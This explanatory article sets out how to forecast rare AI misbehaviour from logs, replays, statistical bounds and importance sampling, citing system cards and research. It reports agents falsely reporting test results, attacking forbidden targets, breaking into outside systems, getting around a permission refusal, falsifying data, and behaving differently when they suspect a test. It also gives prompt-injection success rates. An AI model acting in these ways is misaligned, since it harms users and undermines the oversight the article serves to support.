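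The second check matters more for forecasting. A simulated session can look realistic and still leave out the rare event that triggers a failure. If the coding agent invents test results mainly when the test command times out, and the simulator always returns results promptly, the replay will contain too few false reports. Giving the simulator access to the original session helps because it can then reproduce that session's timeouts and connection failures. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A team should compare how often tools fail in its replays and its logs before trusting the forecast.

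### Replaying older public conversations

Outside researchers can't normally use a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who used older ChatGPT models for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. They replayed 100,000 of these through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

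*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The log-scale method again broadly separated common behaviours from rare ones, with a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a behaviour seen once in a thousand turns from one seen once in a million, but too imprecise for planning how many reviewers a team needs.

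Ranking the models within each category is a better test because it removes the large differences between categories. This gave an average rank correlation of 0.57. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although the conversations are older than the behaviour. So old prompts can reveal a new fault if they contain requests that trigger it.

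They worked much less well for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An outside researcher studying the coding agent would need a public collection of coding sessions, preferably one checked against private logs.

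Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer may show no sign of the doubts in the reasoning behind it. A false report about tests should be easier to grade than concealed uncertainty when the reasoning is missing, as long as the log shows whether the test command ran.

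Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 of the prompts through 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the replay and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may reveal its tendency to misbehave in serious situations, or that both tests may mostly measure common faults such as inventing facts. They didn't check either ranking against real rates at the other companies, so the correlation doesn't show that WildChat prompts can be used to forecast how those companies' models behave.

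### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since used replays in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast rates for GPT-5.5 by replaying conversations from GPT-5.4. The card described the method as experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases", which showed up as differences between GPT-5.4's replayed and real rates. The forecast rate of fabricated facts rose, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives.

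Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replayed GPT-5.5 conversations through GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. To check the environment, OpenAI also replayed them through GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real rates. The median error in this check was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures leave out any change in what users ask, so they are not forecast errors. The median is also barely affected by occasional large misses, which accounted for most of the error in the GPT-5.4 test.

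The card compares the two replays with each other, which removes distortions that affect both models equally. It reports four statistically significant changes, including a fall of about 30% in misrepresenting completed work and a rise of 40% in disallowed sexual content. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 20 categories and no real changes, this would still produce about two significant results on average, so some of the four may be noise.

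OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation so much that the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. For example, in the GPT-5.5 card it forecast about 56 harassment cases per 100,000 turns. In the GPT-5.6 card it forecast 8.6 for the next model, without listing harassment among the significant changes. Most of that drop probably comes from the change in how cases were measured.

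A team that keeps improving its method will have this problem every time unless it saves the old method long enough to score it. The coding agent's team could store each forecast with the prefixes, grader instructions and software that produced it, then use the same instructions and software to regrade a sample of live tasks after release.

The GPT-5.6 card contains a partial check of this method for coding. Replays of internal sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use. This supports the method, but some of the prefixes came from sessions with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's logs.

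OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, using a tool simulator in place of live systems. The monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at severity 3 or above and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. A later appendix compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 tasks and reports 66 flags for the older model and 42 for the newer one, a reduction of 36%. The corresponding interval is about 6% to 57%, so the rate fairly clearly fell, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

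The total can also fall while some categories rise. Astra had fewer flags for deception but more for searching for credentials (passwords and access keys), so a lower total gives little reassurance to a company that mainly worries about leaked passwords. OpenAI treats the results as an additional signal about internal use, because its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

Models have so far been less likely to recognise replays as tests, which is a clear advantage over traditional tests. In the original study, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the forecast of bad behaviour too low.

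That advantage may be shrinking. In the internal coding replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those sessions came from several models, so the comparison is not direct. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which suggests that expressed awareness did not cause the improvement. This check can't account for suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

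OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and argues that similar scores from a newer model therefore mean that safety is getting worse. A team can check whether replays are becoming more misleading by comparing live and replayed rates for the same model after each release. If the live rate exceeds the replayed rate by a larger factor each time, the team should give the replay less weight in the next forecast.

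## Behaviour the logs do not contain

The team cannot measure the rate of a behaviour that never appears in its live logs or replays. Suppose the coding agent has not deleted a customer's files without permission in any of its 10,200 logged tasks. The observed rate is zero, but the agent has the access it would need, so zero isn't a believable forecast. The team can still use those tasks to work out an upper bound on the true rate.

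### The rule of three

If the true rate is $p$ and the tasks are independent, the probability of no cases in $N$ tasks is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad N\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the bound is about $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is 0.03%, or one task in 3,400, for the agent's 10,200 tasks, and 1.5% for the 200 tasks since the update. A chat service with 300,000 clean conversations could still have a true rate of one in 100,000, which would mean ten cases a day if it handles a million conversations a day.

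$N$ is the number of independent units in which the grader would have noticed a case. If the 300,000 conversations carry as much information as 150,000 independent ones, and the grader catches one case in five, $N$ falls to 30,000 and the bound rises to one in 10,000.

### How far the prior decides the answer

The true rate may be far below this bound, so a forecast also needs a prior. Laplace's rule, $(K+1)/(N+2)$, assumes a flat prior and gives about 3.3 in a million for $K=0$ cases in $N=300{,}000$ conversations.

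Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the estimate after a clean record is $a/(a+b+N)$. When $N$ is much larger than $a$ and $b$, this is roughly $a/N$, and $a$ comes entirely from the prior. Raising $a$ from 0.5 to 1 then doubles the estimate, whereas it would increase the estimate by only 4% if the record contained 12 cases. The table shows the estimates under four priors for the same 300,000 clean conversations.

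| Prior | Expected rate, per million | Chance of at least one case in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (Laplace's rule) | 3.3 | 77% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1.7 | 52% |
| Every factor of ten from one in a billion up to 1 equally likely | 0.44 | 19% |
| 50% chance that the behaviour is impossible, otherwise flat | 0.00001 | 0.0003% |

The third prior seems the most sensible for a behaviour of unknown rarity, but its lower limit is arbitrary. Moving the limit from one in a billion to one in a million raises the result from 19% to 85%. A team in this position should publish the bound and say which prior produced any lower figure. It could also base the prior on how often comparable behaviours occurred in earlier versions of the system.

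### Why testing can't show very high reliability

With a flat prior, the chance that the next $M$ units are clean after $N$ clean ones is $(N+1)/(N+M+1)$, or about one half when $M$ equals $N$. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about running time in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts without strong beliefs and sees a program run for a year without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of running for another year without failing.

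They considered requirements such as one failure in a billion hours for the most critical aircraft systems. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take around a billion failure-free hours, or more than 100,000 years. Good development practice, experience with earlier products, redundant programs and mathematical proof can each add some confidence, but they concluded that none could close so large a gap. They thought designers should avoid relying on software for a level of reliability that nobody can demonstrate.

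The coding agent's team would have the same difficulty with a much weaker requirement. To show with 95% confidence that the agent deletes files in fewer than one task in ten million, the team would need 30 million tasks without a deletion. At 1,000 tasks a week, that would take 577 years, and the agent changes every few weeks.

This calculation assumes that each task shows only whether the system misbehaved. With a language model, anyone can learn more by running the same query many times and measuring how close the model comes to misbehaving.

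### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this extra information to forecast behaviour in deployments much larger than the test. The method has six steps.

1. Sample some queries from the same source as the ones users will send.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. It is often tiny but above zero.
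3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, record the share $S$ of queries that score at least as high. In a sample of 1,000, this is 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth.
5. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to those ten points. The slope $a$ is negative.
6. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ deployment queries, find the score that only one query in $n$ should reach. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives

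$$\psi = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample has a distribution that tends towards one of three shapes. With one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of scores above a given value falls in almost a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow this pattern, partly by analogy with how regularly language models' errors shrink with more training.

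Suppose the coding agent's team tests 1,000 tasks. The riskiest has a 0.1% probability of ending in a deletion, and the tenth riskiest has a 0.01% probability. For simplicity, the team draws the line through only these two points. As the share of tasks falls by a factor of ten, from 1% to 0.1%, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. It should fall by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The riskiest of 10,000 tasks would then have a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%. The team could make this forecast without having seen a deletion in ordinary use.

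In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries asking for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Repeated sampling would have taken too much compute at this scale, so they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten queries, with fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

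| Forecast quantity | Fitted tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one case | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average (geometric mean). The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal, so it tended to err on the side of caution.

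The last row of the table matters most to someone running a service. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and gets one answer, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This can be high even when every query is fairly safe. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 50,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, there is an 86% chance that it occurs at least once.

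Two smaller experiments came closer to ordinary use. In one, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. They tested only topics where none of the first 100 queries worked more than half the time. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error was only 0.06, but answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act.

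The forecasts depend on ten queries, so one unusual query can move the line considerably. The sample may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Most importantly, the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails, and they note that attackers adapt their queries to the model.

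### Estimating a rare probability with an unsafe copy

Measuring a probability of 0.01% by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs for each query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model that misbehaves often, sample answers from it, and then correct for how much less likely the real model is to write each answer. The estimate from $k$ answers is

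$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an answer from the unsafe copy, $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are its probabilities under the real model and the copy, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the right probability, provided that the copy can produce every harmful answer the real model can.

As an example, suppose that on one task the coding agent has a 0.01% probability of deleting files, split equally between two ways of doing it:

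| How the files disappear | Real agent | Unsafe copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct delete command | 0.005% | 20% | 0.00025 |
| A clean-up script that removes too much | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.1 |

Five hundred runs of the real agent would contain no deletion 95% of the time. Five hundred runs of the copy would contain about 100 direct deletions, which add 100 × 0.00025 / 500 = 0.005% to the estimate, the correct rate for the direct command. But in 78% of such samples, the clean-up script would not appear, and the estimate would be half the true value. In the other 22%, the script would raise the estimate to 0.025% or more. The average over many samples is correct, but any single estimate is usually too low because the copy rarely uses the script.

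Angell and colleagues build the copy with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. They compare the signals on harmful and harmless examples and use the difference to push the model towards harmful answers. A stronger push produces more harmful answers but makes the copy less like the original. They therefore blend the copy's word choices with the original's, or let the original finish the answer, and choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

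The researchers tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the real model. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and say that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 0.01%. Repeating requests also changed how safe the models looked. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when the researchers took only its most predictable answer. Over 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

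The smallest estimates have no direct check. By the rule of three, 10,000 answers without the behaviour show only that its probability is probably below 0.03%, yet the method's estimate for one request to the model Phi-4 is five in a trillion. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so a team that can reach its model only through an API can't use it. The tests covered single answers from models that don't reason first, whereas a coding agent's task may involve hundreds of steps.

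Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings weren't designed to trick the models being tested, but they could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability of helping to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest rewording. Picking the riskiest of 25 exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but direct sampling confirmed that the differences were real. In a subset of requests sampled 100 times per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their riskiest rewordings.

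This is a serious problem for a fixed list of test prompts, because each request appears in only one of its possible wordings. It affects a large random sample of logs less, since the sample contains the wordings people really use in roughly the right proportions. The sample becomes vulnerable when new users phrase their requests differently.

Angell and colleagues used the same data to forecast risk on held-out queries. If the probability of a harmful answer is below some threshold for a share $F$ of queries, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is $1-F^n$. With $F$ at 99.9% and 1,000 new queries, this is 63%. The forecasts matched the held-out results well. But the researchers split the 7,725 reworded queries at random, so nearly every held-out query probably had another wording of the same request among the queries used to make the forecast. Forecasting risk for new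 kinds of request would be harder.

### How well current methods find rare behaviour

The quality of an importance-sampling estimate depends on whether the unsafe copy misbehaves in the same ways as the real model. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PosteriorBench*, using tasks for which they could know the right answer. They collected 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and used simple text rules to label each response, for example by whether it contained a swear word or mentioned goblins. From these, they chose 21 tasks with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in ten.

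None of the methods combined accuracy with low compute use. A system prompt that encourages the behaviour takes little compute, but the samples were still quite unlike the model's natural misbehaviour, even when the researchers chose from over 100,000 prompts. Training a copy on real examples became competitive only after about a million runs of the model, mostly because the examples have to come from the ordinary sampling that the method was supposed to avoid.

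Steering, the approach that Angell and colleagues use, produced the behaviour in at least 10% of responses on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other nine. Success depended more on the kind of behaviour than on its rarity. Steering always worked for swearing and never for mentions of goblins. Angell and colleagues worked mostly with harmful requests, where steering can weaken a model's known tendency to refuse, so these results are compatible with the savings they report. But a team can't assume the savings will carry over to file deletion.

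Xun and colleagues then used the samplers to estimate the true probabilities from 960 responses each. The most accurate method was wrong by a factor of about four on average, or a little over three when they blended its word choices with the original model's. The best prompt-based methods were wrong by a factor of roughly 20 to 90. Samplers close enough to the real behaviour to need fewer than 960 responses had a median estimate only 7% too low. The rest mostly underestimated the probability, as in the example of the clean-up script.

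For safety, underestimating is worse than overestimating. A low estimate could mean that the behaviour is rare or that the copy has missed some of its forms, and the estimate alone doesn't show which. The task was also about as simple as possible. Every method performed worse on two more complicated behaviours in longer responses, one of which was falsely claiming to have a human body.

### Conditions missing from the record

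All these methods assume that future queries resemble past ones. Suppose that from next week, 10% of the coding agent's tasks will give it permission to manage cloud storage, which it has never had. As in direct standardisation, the overall rate of wrongful deletion will be a weighted average of the rates for the old and new kinds of task. The 10,200 clean tasks put the old kind's rate below about 0.03%, but they give no information about the new kind's rate, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as about 10%, and ten million more clean tasks of the old kind would barely lower that limit.

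Only tasks with the new permission can show whether an agent that is careful with local files is also careful with cloud files. It may be reasonable to expect that it probably will be, but a forecast based on the old logs has to assume how the two rates are related.

Much longer tasks pose a similar problem. If the logged tasks took 50 steps each, the clean record covers 510,000 steps, and the risk per step is probably below 3/510,000. At that limit, a 5,000-step task would carry a risk of 2.9%, or one in 34. This estimate assumes that step 4,000 is as safe as step 40, but an agent that has failed at the same problem for hours may be in a situation that no short task reaches.

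The GPT-6 Astra system card suggests that repeated failure can greatly affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. In the replays of ordinary coding tasks, the monitor had flagged only 0.13% of the same model's answers as seriously misaligned. Nobody could have predicted the 55.4% figure from the 0.13% figure, although the two measure different things and OpenAI ran the exercise without its usual cyber safeguards.

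GPT-6 Astra made no such attacks. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI cautioned in an update that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real use, because the exercise covered two planted services and one unusual kind of task. OpenAI had designed the exercise after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August 2026 report on that incident described hundreds of supposedly isolated agents joining an attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. A rate from ordinary logs could hardly have forecast that attack.

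Small changes in instructions can affect behaviour as much as new tools can. In another test in the card, the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. A team with logs only from the second version would have measured a rate of 0.4% and had no reason to expect 12% from the first.

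New users may bring unfamiliar tasks, and some may be hostile. Ordinary customers rarely try 15 ways of making an agent leak a password, but an attacker may do only that. A base rate from ordinary customers' traffic would be irrelevant to a company that expects such attacks. When the security firm Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that AI models read, the estimated chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

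### Systems that suspect a test

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the system behaves well because it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would cause. At the first rate, about 34 cases would be expected in those 20,000 runs, so the explanation clearly made a difference. By the rule of three, the rate with the explanation is probably below one in 6,700.

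That bound applies to real use only if Astra would behave the same way there. Across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of samples. If half of the 20,000 clean runs were clean because Astra suspected a test, only the other 10,000 would count, and the bound would double to one in 3,300. If Astra often suspected a test without writing it down, far fewer would count. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

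A system's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise the measured rate of harmful behaviour. The AI Security Institute noted that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercise was simulated, and that it might attack outside targets only when it believed they were fake. The institute had not yet established whether it did. Running more similar tests would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error, since the system would suspect those tests too. Logs from real use are less affected by this problem, but they can't show what an agent would do with an opportunity it has not yet had.

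### Logs and stress tests together

Log-based forecasts can be unsafe when a clean record is taken as evidence of safety in general. The failures people most want to prevent are rare and severe, and they tend to happen under new conditions that the logs do not cover. A low forecast of failure may then lead a team to grant permissions it would otherwise have withheld.

The objection that logs omit some behaviour is weaker against a forecast that states which conditions it covers. Most of next week's tasks will probably resemble last week's, and for those the bound of one deletion in 3,400 is informative. The team also has to plan for common failures, such as false test reports, which it can measure well from the logs. For conditions the logs do not cover, the team needs stress tests, which deliberately create situations where the agent might misbehave.

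A stress test alone does not give a deployment rate, because it makes the dangerous situation far more common than it is in practice. Logs can often be used to estimate how common that situation really is. In one of OpenAI's stress tests, a second model had just refused GPT-5.6 Sol permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar, and exploited a weakness in the permission system in 0.3% of runs. Suppose the coding agent behaved the same way and such refusals occurred in 1% of its logged tasks. It would then exploit the weakness in 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.003% of tasks, or about one in 33,000. There would be about a 74% chance that its 10,200 logged tasks contained no case, so the stress test would reveal a risk that probably could not be found from the logs alone.

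This doesn't work for the cloud-storage permission, because no log shows how often the permission will create a dangerous opportunity. The team can instead limit the share of tasks that receive it. If 1% of tasks get the permission, it can add at most one percentage point to the overall deletion rate, however badly the agent behaves. After 300 tasks with the permission and no deletions, the rule of three puts the deletion rate for such tasks below 1%, and the team could grant the permission to more tasks. If even one deletion would be intolerable, no practical number of tasks without a deletion is enough, and the team should withhold the permission or require a person to approve every deletion.
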